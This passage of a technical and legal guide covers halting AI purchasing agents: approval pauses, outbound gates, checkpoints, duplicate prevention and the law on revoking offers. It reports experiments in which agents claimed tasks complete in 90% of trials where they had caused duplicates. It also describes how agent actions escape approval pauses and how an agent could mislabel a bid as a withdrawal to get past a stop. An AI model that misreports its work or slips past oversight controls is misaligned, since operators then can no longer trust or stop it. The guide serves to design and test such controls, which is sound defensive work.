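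Khan tested whether real models trigger this failure by running four of them in LangGraph on three tasks chosen because they tend to provoke it. The action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. Out of 300 runs per model, this happened in 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's chat model.

The test workflow put the approval request on one branch and the important action on another. This made the action almost certain to escape the approval pause whenever a model called for it and a harmless lookup in the same turn, and it escaped every time. The figure of 215 mainly measures how often these models make the two calls together on tasks that invite it, and is not an estimate of how often approval pauses fail in businesses. GPT-4o, which made them together most often, is an old model.

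The pattern almost vanished on more natural tasks. Khan recorded GPT-4o and Claude on a public test made of retail and airline customer-service conversations. Of the 431 turns with tool calls, 71 included an action that changed something, and none of those also included a harmless lookup. The models tended to gather information first and then act one step at a time. GPT-4o made two or more changes at once in nine of its 52 turns that included a change, and Claude never did. Making several changes at once is arguably worse than combining a change with a lookup, because a manager who is asked about one change may not know that another has gone ahead.

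The task matters a great deal, though. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that naturally involve two separate actions, such as publishing software and announcing it, the model requested both at once in all 500 runs. A buyer's agent does this kind of job when it accepts a price and creates the purchase order, or when it asks ten suppliers for quotes at the same time. An agent that runs each negotiation separately and sends one message at a time would rarely have this problem.

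Khan also collected 13 public reports from developers whose pauses, cancellations or restarts didn't work as expected. Some describe repeated actions and cancelled work that carried on. None describes an action that went ahead while a person was deciding, so the evidence for that failure still comes only from experiments.

Late actions after a cancellation are probably the more relevant risk for a negotiation agent, since they don't depend on how the model arranges its calls. They are also limited, because each run can usually complete only the action already in progress. If sending a message takes two seconds, a cancellation in the running example would come while a faulty bid was being sent about one time in five. The 20 faulty bids in the queue are a much bigger problem, and cancelling the run doesn't affect them.

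Temporal did not prevent all of these failures when Khan tested it. It is one of the best-known durable-execution engines, which record every completed step so that a program can continue after a crash. By design, it didn't repeat completed actions after a restart. But parallel actions still went ahead while the program waited for approval, and Temporal doesn't claim in its documentation that they will wait. A tool that regularly reported back to Temporal stopped after a cancellation, but one that didn't report back finished its action. Tools that ran past their time limit also finished. Temporal documents these last two behaviours, so developers who have read the manual can plan for them.

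### Credentials, the queue and the network

Okta, which makes login management software, describes a kill switch for AI agents in which an administrator manually disables the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorisation server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't get new tokens, but the ones it already holds stay valid until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them. Okta says that no alarm triggers the switch automatically, and it advises customers who need a fast response to set up their own alerts and written instructions.

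Old tokens keep working because many systems check only a token's signature and expiry date, without contacting the issuer, so even an explicit revocation may have no effect. The usual remedy is to give tokens a short lifetime. A one-minute token allows at most six faulty bids to go out, but the agent has to renew it every minute, and a short fault in the login service will stop all 400 negotiations.

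Before relying on revocation, an operator should find out which program holds which credential. If the sending program logs in to the mail server with its own password, revoking the agent's token won't stop queued messages. If the agent and the buyers share a mailbox password, changing it locks out the buyers, who need to read the suppliers' replies.

Pausing the queue holds back the 20 faulty bids waiting in it. However, the sending program may take out messages in batches for speed. If it takes ten at a time, it could still send ten messages it collected before the pause, about five of them faulty. The operator can avoid this by having the program take out one message at a time, which is fast enough for most negotiation. Some messages may also bypass the queue, such as those an agent types into a supplier's portal through a web browser.

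A network block is the crudest method, but it is a useful backup because it works even when the agent's software no longer responds. It should cover the sending program as well as the model. It can't stop messages already handed to an outside mail service, and it may cut off suppliers' replies accepting an offer. An operator with a working gate would use the network block mainly against an intruder, or when messages are leaving by a route nobody can identify.

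### An outbound gate

The outbound gate that holds suspicious bids for review can also carry out a stop. This is the design in outline:

```
When the agent produces a message:
    save it in the queue with its counterparty, product and type

For each message in the queue:
    if it is a withdrawal:
        allowed = a person has approved this exact text
                  for this counterparty
    otherwise:
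        allowed = the stop flag is set to "run"
                  for this counterparty and product
    if the check gives no answer:
        allowed = no
    if allowed:
        record "sending", send the message, record the result
    otherwise:
        keep the message and alert the person on duty
```

The most important detail is when the program checks the flag. If it checked when the agent wrote each message, all 20 faulty bids in the queue would have passed before 14:06 and would still go out. Checking just before sending stops them. It also cuts the delay to less than the five seconds of a flag read at intervals, because a stop misses only a message that is between the check and the sending, normally a gap of milliseconds. If the program crashes, the record it made before sending shows which messages were being sent, so it doesn't send them twice when work resumes.

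Setting the flag by counterparty and product lets the operator stop some outgoing messages without stopping the rest. For example, the operator can set everything to "stop" at 14:06 and, five minutes later, set everything except packaging back to "run".

Only the gate should hold the passwords for the mail server, the portals and the suppliers' systems, so that the agent can't send a message without going through it. If the agent needs its own password, for example to read a portal, the operator should ask for one that doesn't allow it to submit bids.

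Khan built and tested such a gate, called SoundGate. It runs as a separate program, and every tool must get permission from it before acting. The gate holds each action until a person decides, and continues to block it if the person rejects it. It also blocks repeats of actions it has already released and all actions from cancelled runs. When all actions went through SoundGate, the number that escaped during a pause fell from 215 in 1,200 runs to none. SoundGate also blocked the other failures Khan had found in the six frameworks, and held back a parallel action in Temporal.

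As Khan stresses, these results hold only if every path to the outside passes through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect one tool, that tool can bypass the gate, and nobody may notice. Khan's remedy is to have the operating system block all network connections from the agent's tools except the one to the gate. The forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time someone uses it. The connecting code is only 22 lines of Python, but finding every tool that can act on the outside world takes more work, and could take far more in a large company.

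The gate adds little delay. In a test on 20 customer-service conversations lasting 30 to 40 seconds each, it added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each action that changed something. It released all 20 legitimate actions, but 20 is too few to show that it almost never blocks a legitimate action. In a separate load test, a version that saves every decision to disk before answering handled about 12,000 requests a second from 128 connections. If an operator ran 10,000 negotiations at once, the largest number Pactum claims, and each sent one message a minute, the gate would have to handle about 167 messages a second.

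Khan also checked a model of the gate's core logic with mathematical tools and found two errors that ordinary tests had missed. The proofs don't cover the network, the operating system or a tool that never contacts the gate. SoundGate doesn't check prices. It would let through an approved bid of 530 euros, so an operator still needs to check bids against its own copy of the limits.

### When the gate cannot read the flag

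The gate will eventually fail to read the stop flag, perhaps because a database is down. It fails closed if it then refuses to send, and fails open if it sends anyway. Khan argues that the gate should fail closed when actions are irreversible, because failing open turns every fault in the gate into a way around it.

In the running example, however, a full stop is worthwhile only if the chance that the agent needs stopping is above 4.4%. On an ordinary day, the chance is far smaller.

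But the two events are unlikely to be independent. A faulty software update can damage both the price table and the flag, and an intruder who wants the agent to keep sending has good reason to disable the flag. Holding sound proposals costs a predictable amount per hour, whereas an agent that fails open can't be stopped at the gate until someone repairs the flag. Meanwhile, it may be making commitments much larger than an order for boxes. Failing closed is therefore the better default, but the operator has to keep the failures short.

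Running several copies of the gate lets another take over if one fails. Khan ran three copies on one computer and shut down the leading one without warning. Another took over within 1.9 seconds and still blocked a repeat of an action that the first had released. A hold of that length costs about four euros in the running example. Copies in distant data centres would be slower, because they have to agree over that distance before answering.

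An operator could also let the gate rely on its last reading for 30 seconds before it starts blocking messages. This would avoid holding messages during brief network faults. If somebody ordered a stop in those 30 seconds, up to three faulty bids could still go out, with an expected overpayment of 1,500 euros. That may be acceptable for routine orders but not for a five-year contract, so the gate might apply the grace period only to deals below a certain value.

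Failing closed also creates work for people. SoundGate won't start if it finds damage in the middle of its saved record, which is safe but leaves every proposal on hold until someone repairs the file. Proposals also go out of date while they wait. Khan describes a small separate program that rejects any action still undecided after a set time. For a negotiation agent, this would stop a bid based on Monday's paper prices from going out on Wednesday when the flag comes back.

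### Confirmations and withdrawals

The gate controls only what the agent sends. A purchasing system that confirms accepted deals through its own connection would still confirm the four faulty ones, so it has to read the same stop flag before each confirmation and hold the confirmation if it can't read the flag.

The stop may also need to cover other programs. A sales or purchasing tool might remind a supplier after three days that a proposal is still open, even if the proposal is a faulty bid. A scheduled job might turn accepted prices into orders overnight. Operators can find such programs by listing every account and system that sent anything to a supplier in the past three months, then checking which ones the stop reaches.

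A deal can also have more than one commit point. Khan's example is a card payment, where a business first reserves the money and later collects it. Blocking the collection leaves the reservation in place. In purchasing, the acceptance, the order and the payment may each be sent by a different route, so each needs its own check. If the operator can have a person approve only one of them, it should normally be the one that is hardest to undo.

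The gate also has to let withdrawals through during a stop, because suppliers can still accept the 30 faulty bids they haven't answered. The pseudocode therefore checks withdrawals separately, without reading the stop flag, so they can go out even if the flag is set to "stop" or the gate can't read it.

If the agent could label its own messages, it could use an exception like this to send a new bid marked as a withdrawal. The label should come from the screen where a person approves withdrawals, which the agent can't use. SoundGate accepts an approval only with a code calculated from a secret key, and in Khan's test it refused forged approvals. Each approval should also apply to one exact text. One option Khan describes is for the gate to identify each message by a code calculated from its content. Changing a single word then produces a different code, and the approval no longer applies.

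A withdrawal shouldn't contain new terms. "We withdraw our bid of 530 euros and can offer 500" includes a new bid, which the stop should hold back like any other proposal. A fixed template without a price field avoids the problem.

If the operator has blocked the network or cancelled the mail password, even an approved withdrawal can't go out through the gate. The buyer then needs another way to write to suppliers, such as a separate mailbox on a computer outside the block. The list of who received which bid also has to be outside the block, or the buyer won't know whom to write to.

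## Preserving the state of each negotiation

After a stop, an operator needs its records both to resume 400 unfinished negotiations and to prove later what it proposed, to whom and when. These purposes conflict because the agent needs the latest position to resume, so its record changes with every message, but a record that somebody could have changed has little value as evidence.

Suppose an agent bids 530 euros at 14:03, when its limit is 530, and a buyer corrects the limit in its saved state to 500 at 14:20. The agent can now resume with the right limit, but the record makes its earlier bid look like a breach. Overwriting the old limit also destroys the operator's best evidence in any later dispute with the AI supplier over whether the model or the price table was at fault.

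The usual solution is a log that lets programs add entries but not change old ones. The correction becomes a new entry at 14:20, and software works out the current state by going through the entries in order. Temporal, the durable-execution engine that Khan tested, keeps an event history like this for every run, as its *What is idempotency?* explains. When someone orders a stop, the operator should also copy the log and calculate a hash of the copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. If the legal department keeps the hash, nobody in purchasing can edit the copy unnoticed, although the hash can't show that the original entries were right.

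Most of the technical evidence on saving state comes from software documentation and experiments with agents in general. The legal duties come from ordinary rules on evidence and data protection.

### What to save

| Record | Use when resuming | Use as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Messages exactly as sent and received, with times | Shows what each side last proposed | The wording may decide whether a proposal was an offer |
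| Delivery receipts | Prevent a second copy of the same bid | Show whether and when a bid arrived |
| Stage of each proposal | Separates queued, open, accepted and confirmed proposals | Shows what the stop caught in time |
| Limits then in force | Identify the bids that were too high | Show whether the agent or the table was wrong |
| Model version and instructions | Reveal whether the agent has changed since | Help to trace a bad bid to an update |
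| Results of lookups and other tool calls | Save repeating them | Show what the agent knew when it bid |
| Pending timers | Show which reminders and deadlines are coming | Explain a message that nobody ordered |
| Who ordered the stop, when and why | Shows whom to ask before resuming | Shows how quickly the operator reacted |

The operator should save each message as it left the mail server, not as the model wrote it. Many companies' mail servers add a footer, and one such as "subject to written confirmation" could matter more in a dispute than anything the agent wrote.

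The record should also contain the actual number for each limit the agent used. If it refers only to "the current packaging table", a reader can't tell what the limit was once somebody has changed the table. The record should not contain passwords, because copies of the saved state may end up with investigators, lawyers and the AI supplier.

### Why the conversation is not enough

The model's conversation is the easiest thing to save, but it doesn't show whether a bid is still queued or has reached the supplier. In both cases the model has written "we can offer 530". From the conversations alone, the operator couldn't tell the 40 queued proposals from the 100 that suppliers have received.

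*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) defines an agent's state as its goal, the conversation so far, any memory or retrieved material, the available tools and the environment, which includes databases, files and the time. For each call, the program around the model assembles parts of this state into the text the model receives. To find out why the agent bid 530, an operator needs that text, including the price limit and supplier data the program inserted.

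Running the model again won't reliably fill gaps in a negotiation's saved state. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A different token early in a message can lead to a different price at the end. Fixing the random numbers makes a rerun repeatable only if everything else stays the same.

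Sending the same request to a rented model again usually doesn't reproduce the same answer. The AI supplier's servers process several customers' requests together, and the number of requests in the group changes the order in which the computer adds up numbers. This changes the rounding slightly, sometimes enough to change which token the model chooses. Willison (2025) quotes research by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which concluded that this varying load is the main reason the same request gets different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary of the research, reports 80 different answers from 1,000 runs of one prompt on standard software. With modified calculations, all 1,000 were identical, but the model ran more slowly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) therefore treats exact repetition as an engineering problem that developers can solve, but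 an operator that rents its model can't make those modifications itself.

The AI supplier may change the model while a negotiation is paused. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with its answers to help customers notice such changes. The fingerprint is worth saving with each message.

A rerun is therefore poor evidence of what the agent did or why, unless the agent's prices come from ordinary code. In that case, anyone with the saved inputs can calculate the same price again.

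### Checkpoints and durable execution

A checkpoint is a saved record of the agent's state that someone can use to resume or examine the work. According to LangChain's documentation, the company's LangGraph software saves a checkpoint when a run pauses for a person's answer, then waits as long as necessary.

Durable execution saves more detail. For one bid, it works like this:

1. The program looks up the limit, and the engine records the result, 530 euros.
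2. The program asks the model for a message, and the engine records the text.
3. The program puts the message in the queue, and the engine records that this step is complete.
4. The computer crashes, and another computer starts the program from the top.
5. For each completed step, the engine hands back the recorded result without doing the work again. The program then continues with the first step that has no result.

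The record includes the model's text, so the restarted program reuses the same bid instead of asking the model for a new one. This works only if writing the message and sending it are separate steps. If they are a single step and it fails halfway, the model writes the message again.

The engine also returns recorded results that are wrong. If somebody corrects the price table during the pause, the program will still get 530 from step 1. To use the corrected price, the operator has to restart the run from before the lookup. Restate lets operators restart a finished or failed run from a chosen step, but by default a restart ignores all earlier progress, so a supplier in the fourth round of bargaining could receive a new opening bid.

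Temporal offers three ways to stop a run. Temporal's *Workflow Pause* covers pausing, and Temporal's *Cancellation and termination* covers the other two.

| Control | What happens | Can the run continue? | Use in a negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | No new step starts, but a running step can finish | Yes, from the same state | A wrong price table |
| Cancel | The program receives the request and runs its clean-up code | No | A negotiation the operator wants to end in an orderly way |
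| Terminate (kill) | The run closes at once and no clean-up code runs | No | A run that no longer responds |

Temporal records who used each control and why, and it keeps a run's history after the run is terminated. But somebody has to enable its pause feature beforehand, and Temporal doesn't indicate when the steps that were already running have finished. The pause also applies to one run at a time, so an operator with 400 negotiations in separate runs needs a script to pause them all. Restate can pause all runs of one agent with a single command.

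"Pause" means different things in different products. Hatchet's *Pausing Workflows* describes a pause that keeps new runs from starting while existing runs continue. If each negotiation is one long run, an operator who paused the workflow with 400 negotiations open would prevent new ones from starting, but the agent would keep bidding in all 400.

Switching off the computer may not stop the agent either. A durable-execution engine is designed to survive crashes, and Temporal's *Activity Definition* explains that the engine retries a step if it receives no response. If someone shuts down the machine at 14:06, another may pick up the same negotiations a minute later, so the stop order has to go to the engine.

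Restoring an old checkpoint can also bring back an approval the agent has already used. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) tested this with a single-use approval. When the receiving service checked only the approval's signature, both attempts to reuse it succeeded. When the service kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt. A purchasing system should therefore keep that list itself, outside the state an operator might restore.

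### One queued bid, sent twice

One of the 20 faulty proposals in the queue is a bid of 530 euros per thousand for 100,000 boxes. Suppose one step of the program queues this bid and then asks a manager whether the agent may also discuss a longer contract. The operator pauses everything before the manager answers. If the step restarts from its beginning when work resumes, as Khan saw in LangGraph, the program queues a second copy of the bid. If nobody notices, the supplier gets two bids for 100,000 boxes and may reasonably conclude that the buyer wants 200,000.

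An idempotency key, a unique label on an action, prevents this by letting the receiving system recognise and ignore a repeat. The program labels the bid "negotiation 217, proposal 4" before queuing it. When the second copy arrives, the queue finds that label in its records and discards the copy.

The program has to create the label, because a model may invent a new one when it repeats a request. Zheng and colleagues had an agent transfer money through a simulated bank that checked for repeated reference numbers. After the transfer, they restored the agent to an earlier checkpoint, and it wrote the request again with a new reference number. The bank could not recognise the second request as a repeat, and it paid twice in all ten trials. Ten runs without a restore produced no duplicates. The experiment used one model, Qwen3-32B, and is too small to give a general failure rate. Zheng and colleagues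 also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guaranteed a tool would act exactly once.

A label calculated from the message text has a similar weakness, since the model may write "530 euros" the first time and "EUR 530" the next. Temporal suggests combining the run and step identifiers, which stay the same when the engine retries. But a reset starts a new run with a new identifier, so a label made from the negotiation and proposal numbers is safer.

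Keys can also cause the queue to send a mistaken bid. Suppose somebody corrects the table and the agent now bids 490, but under the old key. The queue ignores the corrected bid as a repeat and later sends the one for 530. The operator should cancel proposal 4 in the queue and give the new bid a new key, proposal 5. If two bids arrive with the same key and different terms, the queue should hold both and alert a person. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) reports that Stripe, a payments company, rejects a repeated key that comes with different details.

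With email, all this checking has to happen on the operator's side, because a supplier's mail server will usually deliver both copies.

### When nobody knows whether a bid went out

The running example assumes that no message is in transit at 14:06. Suppose instead that the gate loses power just after handing the bid to the mail server. The gate's log entry for the bid is still "sending", which doesn't show whether the supplier has it. Recording "sent" before sending would create the opposite problem, because the log could then list bids as sent that never left.

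An agent that checks the Sent folder and resends a missing bid can create a duplicate, because the first bid may still be on its way. Li tested how well nine recent models handle this kind of check in 25,930 trials, using six simulated services, including email, and deliberately causing faults. When a request had gone through and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models nearly always checked first, and they repeated the action in 0.5% of trials. When the request was still on its way, they checked, found nothing and tried again, and 56% of trials ended with a duplicate.

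All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating the request still caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using a record that updated late, such as a Sent folder that ran two minutes behind. They waited for the record to update, but the original request hadn't finished yet.

Li proves that checking the records can't by itself prevent duplicate requests unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take. Until a late message appears, the records look the same as if it had been lost, so an agent that resends lost messages within ten minutes will also resend one that takes eleven minutes to appear. If both copies carry the same idempotency key, the receiving service ignores the later one. When Li offered keys on every action that needed one, the share of trials with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first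 request without a key or changed the key on the second attempt.

Li chose the faults, so these percentages don't measure how often real email goes wrong. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the trials in which they had caused a duplicate, so a model's own account is unreliable. Agents also did better when they had no way to check than when the check was slow or incomplete, mainly because agents with no way to check asked a person.

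An operator who has paused an agent can take more time than the agents in Li's tests could, and can also read the mail server's log. Emails normally carry a Message-ID, a unique code in the header. If the gate sets this code and saves it before sending, a person or a simple program can match the gate's log to the server's.

| Mail server's records | What probably happened | What to do |
|---|---|---|
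| No trace of the Message-ID, and the log is complete | The bid never left the gate | Return it to the queue under the same key for review |
| The message is waiting to go out | The supplier doesn't have it yet | Delete it from the mail server |
| The supplier's server replied with code 250 | The supplier has it | Mark it as received and unanswered |
| The connection broke before a reply | It could be either | Treat it as open, but don't resend it |
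| The message bounced | The supplier probably doesn't have it | Mark it as undelivered and keep the bounce message |

The same comparison reveals any emails that bypassed the gate.

If the logs don't show whether a sound bid arrived, a person can ask the supplier. Asking about a faulty bid is risky because it reminds the supplier of a very good price. Withdrawing the faulty bid is safer because doing so causes little harm if the bid never arrived.

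Some duplicates are beyond the operator's control. *Duplicate messages and SMTP* (Partridge, 1988) describes receiving servers that accept an email but take too long to confirm it, so the sending server gives up waiting and sends the email again. Partridge recommended that the sending server wait at least five minutes for the reply. Both copies normally carry the same Message-ID, which helps to show that they are one bid. A proposal number in the text helps the supplier's staff recognize this too.

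### What keeps changing during a pause

Time keeps passing while an agent is paused. In Temporal, timers keep running, and the engine records incoming messages, called signals, for the program to handle when it resumes. This approach is mostly right for a negotiation.

| Event during the pause | What to record | What the software must not do by itself |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier accepts a bid | The text and arrival time | Confirm the deal or create an order |
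| A supplier asks a question or makes a counter-offer | The text, arrival time and any deadline | Reply |
| A supplier's offer expires | The time it expired | Accept it later from the old saved state |
| A reminder comes due | That it came due | Send it |
| Market prices or the price table change | The old and new values, with times | Replace open bids |

The software needs to record acceptances and messages with short deadlines, and also alert a person to them. If a supplier offers boxes at 470 euros until 17:00 and the software only files the message, the operator will miss a good price that a buyer could have accepted by hand.

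The record should show when each message arrived, not when the agent read it. Suppose that while the agent is paused, a supplier writes "agreed" at 14:20 and the buyer withdraws the bid at 14:30. If the agent resumes at 15:00, a program that dates messages when it processes them would record the acceptance at 15:00, after the withdrawal, and the order may decide whether there is a contract.

Developers also have to check that the paused software can receive replies. Temporal accepts signals during a pause but rejects messages called updates. If the program passes suppliers' replies to the agent as updates, it has to store them elsewhere until the pause ends. The program then works through all the saved signals and expired timers, so three days of reminders could go out within minutes. The gate should stay closed until a person has reviewed them.

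### Keeping evidence

In the United States, a business generally has to preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. A supplier's threat to sue over a bid of 530 euros would normally trigger this duty, which may begin earlier. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when electronic records are lost because a party didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, and they can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side's case, a federal court may order measures to repair that harm. The court may presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, or decide the case against that party, only if that party meant to deprive the other side of the records.

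Practice Direction 57AD, which governs disclosure in the Business and Property Courts of England and Wales, requires a party that knows it may end up in court to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant documents. This includes suspending routine deletion, notifying relevant staff in writing, and taking reasonable steps to ensure that others who hold documents on its behalf don't delete them.

For a negotiation agent, routine deletion includes automatically emptying a mailbox after 90 days and discarding the engine's histories of finished runs. An operator should be able to suspend both for selected negotiations, and should ask its AI supplier in writing to suspend routine deletion for those negotiations too.

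The EU AI Act adds logging duties for high-risk systems, a category that probably excludes most purchasing agents. Once these duties apply, Article 12 will require such systems to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 will require providers and the businesses using the systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Even for systems the duties cover, that minimum is too short for many contract disputes. In England, for example, a party usually has six years to sue for breach of contract.

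However, the messages contain the names and words of suppliers' staff, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary. It also lets people ask for deletion, though Article 17 makes an exception for data that a business needs to bring or defend legal claims. This exception may justify keeping the records of the 56 negotiations with faulty bids for years, but it is unlikely to justify keeping all 400 just in case.

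A log that nobody can change makes deletion difficult. One solution is to identify each person in the log by a code and keep names and message texts in a separate store. The operator can then delete the names and texts on schedule and keep the times, prices and stages in the log. During a dispute, the operator has to preserve both the log and the store, because the log doesn't contain the message texts.

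### Records that only the AI supplier has

If the AI supplier fails and held the only copy of the negotiation's state, the operator loses the means to resume and much of its proof. Its mailbox may still contain the emails, but chats on the supplier's platform could be gone, along with the timers, the limits in force and the model version behind each bid. The operator might have to ask its counterparties what it had proposed, and they could leave out whatever doesn't suit them. Even complete copies from them wouldn't contain the operator's internal limits, so the operator couldn't use them to show that a wrong table of limits caused the bids.

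The operator should therefore copy new entries to its own storage every few minutes rather than wait for signs of trouble. It should also check that the copies open without the AI supplier's software. Temporal's users, for instance, can encrypt the contents of their histories, which then can't be read without the key.

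## When a proposal can still be withdrawn in law

At 14:06 in the running example, suppliers hold 30 faulty bids that they haven't answered, and they have accepted four more that nobody has confirmed. Whether the operator can withdraw these bids depends on their wording, on which country's law applies and sometimes on which of two emails arrived first. Lawyers use the term "revocation" for withdrawing an offer that has already reached the other side, and most of the rules on it long predate negotiation agents. This general account can't replace a lawyer's advice on a particular case.

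### Why the agent's bid counts as the operator's

An operator can't escape a deal merely by showing that no person wrote or read the bid. The Model Law on Automated Contracting states this principle clearly. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law in July 2024 as a template for national legislation and published it with a guide to each article (UNCITRAL, 2025).

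Under Article 5, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed what an automated system did to form it. The same applies to a single step, such as an offer. Under Article 7, any procedure the parties have agreed on determines whose step it was. Otherwise the step is attributed to the person who uses the system to take such steps, even if the outcome was unexpected.

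It may be unclear who the user is when an AI supplier hosts the agent and writes its software. UNCITRAL lists relevant factors, including who deploys the system, who controls its settings and who benefits from what it does. A buyer that deploys the agent, sets its price limits and receives the boxes is clearly the user. The buyer may still have a claim against its AI supplier, but that claim doesn't release the buyer from its deal with the seller.

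Article 8 makes an exception for some unexpected actions that the other side should have recognised. UNCITRAL lets countries leave this article out when they enact the Model Law, because existing law may already deal with such cases and a special rule for machines could interfere with that law.

The Model Law has no legal force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL's overview of 1 September 2026 lists no enactment, but it has no column for this Model Law, so it may not show one. Kern's 2026 legal review, *From Code to Consent*, had no national adoption to study either. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a project to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws, including this one. In the meantime, Kern suggests that businesses add a clause to their framework agreements applying the Model Law to automated deals between them.

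Existing law often leads to the same result. According to Kern, the prevailing view in Germany is that AI is its user's tool, so a bid binds the buyer if it looks binding to the seller. The United Arab Emirates gives the technology itself legal capacity but still holds the business accountable for what the technology does.

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. Section 10, on errors, mainly helps people who deal with someone else's agent. For example, a salesperson who types 47 euros instead of 470 in a chat with a buyer's agent can undo the error if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it, provided the salesperson reports it promptly and hasn't benefited from it. The buyer can't use this rule for errors by its own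 agent.

Section 10 also covers parties that agree on a procedure for catching errors, such as repeating the price before accepting. If one party follows the procedure and the other doesn't, the first can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it. Most other errors fall under the ordinary law of mistake.

Kern warns that deals across borders can be less certain, because a party may be able to rely on the law of its own country to argue that it never agreed. Some countries, including Argentina and Chile, also require written contracts for international sales, and Kern concludes that an AI can't make a binding declaration in a sale that involves a business there.

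### From a question to a contract

The operator's freedom to withdraw a proposal depends on what kind of proposal it is.

| Stage | Example | Can the buyer take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation to negotiate | "Could you do something around 530?" | Yes, because there is nothing to accept |
| Offer | "We will buy 100,000 boxes at 530 euros per thousand" | Often, until the supplier accepts |
| Irrevocable offer | "We will hold this offer open until Friday" | Generally not before Friday, but English law usually allows it |
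| Accepted offer | The supplier replies "agreed" | Only if the contract or the law of mistake allows it |

Courts generally ask how a reasonable person in the supplier's position would have understood the message. Under Article 14 of the UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG), an offer has to show an intention to be bound, identify the goods, and make it possible to work out the quantity and price. "We could probably live with 530" may be too tentative to count as an offer. But if the agent has closed ten earlier deals with the same supplier in such language, the supplier has a good argument that the two businesses made offers this way.

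A counter-offer from the supplier normally ends the buyer's offer. If the supplier answers a bid of 530 by asking for 540, it can no longer accept the 530. Staff who sort the replies after a stop can therefore treat bids with a clear counter-offer as less urgent. They have to read the replies carefully, though, because one that accepts the price but makes a small change elsewhere may still be an acceptance. Under the CISG, a change to price, payment, quantity or delivery normally makes the reply a counter-offer. Under the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which governs sales of goods in nearly all US states, a reply with extra terms is more likely to count as an acceptance.

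### One bid under four sets of rules

Suppose the operator tries to revoke one of the 30 unanswered bids by email, during office hours:

- 14:03: the buyer's offer reaches the seller.
- 14:08: the seller sends its acceptance.
- 14:10: the buyer's revocation reaches the seller.
- 14:11: the seller's acceptance reaches the buyer.

| Rules | Revocation arrives at 14:10 | Revocation arrives at 14:07 |
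|---|---|---|
| CISG | Too late, contract at 14:11 | In time, unless the offer was irrevocable |
| English law | Probably in time, no contract | In time, usually even if the buyer had promised to wait |
| US law | Probably too late, contract at 14:08 | In time, unless it was a firm offer |
| German law | Too late, contract at 14:11 | Too late, unless the buyer had reserved the right to revoke |

The CISG normally applies between businesses in different member countries, unless their contract excludes it. According to UNCITRAL, the United States, Germany and Singapore are members, but the United Kingdom isn't. A German buyer and an American seller therefore come under the CISG, while two German companies come under the German Civil Code (BGB). The CISG covers only goods, so negotiations over transport or maintenance fall under national law.

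Under Article 15 of the CISG, an offer takes effect when it reaches the seller. The buyer can withdraw even an irrevocable offer with a message that arrives before the offer or at the same time. After that, Article 16 lets the buyer revoke a revocable offer until the seller sends an acceptance. In the example, the seller sends its acceptance at 14:08, but under Article 18 the acceptance takes effect only when it arrives at 14:11. For those three minutes, the buyer can no longer revoke the offer but has no contract yet.

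A revocation that arrives at 14:07 succeeds unless the offer was irrevocable. An offer can become irrevocable if it states a fixed time for acceptance or otherwise indicates that it will stay open, or if the seller reasonably relied on it staying open and acted on that belief, for example, by ordering cardboard. Under Article 17, even an irrevocable offer ends when the seller's rejection reaches the buyer.

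English law gives the buyer the most freedom to withdraw. A revocation takes effect when it reaches the seller, and an emailed acceptance probably takes effect when it reaches the buyer. An acceptance by letter can take effect when it is posted, but in *Thomas v BPE Solicitors* (2010) a High Court judge thought that this rule didn't extend to email. The judge didn't need to decide that point to resolve the case, so a higher court could take a different view. If the judge was right, the revocation at 14:10 takes effect one minute before the acceptance. A promise to keep an offer open doesn't bind the buyer unless the seller gave something in return or the promise was in a deed, a particularly formal document.

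In the United States, an acceptance traditionally takes effect when the seller sends it, which would create a contract at 14:08. Courts developed this rule for mail and don't apply it to telephone conversations. Email is between the two. UETA defines when an electronic message counts as sent and as received, but it doesn't specify at which of these moments the contract forms. If a court held that the acceptance took effect on receipt, the revocation at 14:10 would be in time.

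A revocation at 14:07 would work under either approach, unless the bid was a firm offer. Under section 2-205 of the UCC, a business that deals in such goods can't revoke a signed written offer that gives an assurance that it will stay open, even if the seller paid nothing for that assurance. The assurance lasts for the stated time or, if there is none, for a reasonable time, up to three months. An email can count as a signed writing, so if an agent writes "we'll hold this for you until the end of the month" above the company's name, its operator may be unable to revoke the offer before then.

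German law is the strictest. Under section 145 of the BGB, an offer binds the buyer unless the buyer has ruled this out. Under section 130, the buyer can withdraw the offer only with a message that arrives before it or at the same time, so after 14:03 it is too late. The offer lapses if the seller rejects it or doesn't accept it within the period the buyer set or, if the buyer set none, within the time a reply would normally take.

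Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a similar case in October 2022. A lawyer had emailed a settlement offer and, less than an hour later, emailed again to withdraw it. The court held that the withdrawal came too late because an email between businesses normally arrives once it is ready to open on the recipient's mail server during business hours, even if nobody has read it.

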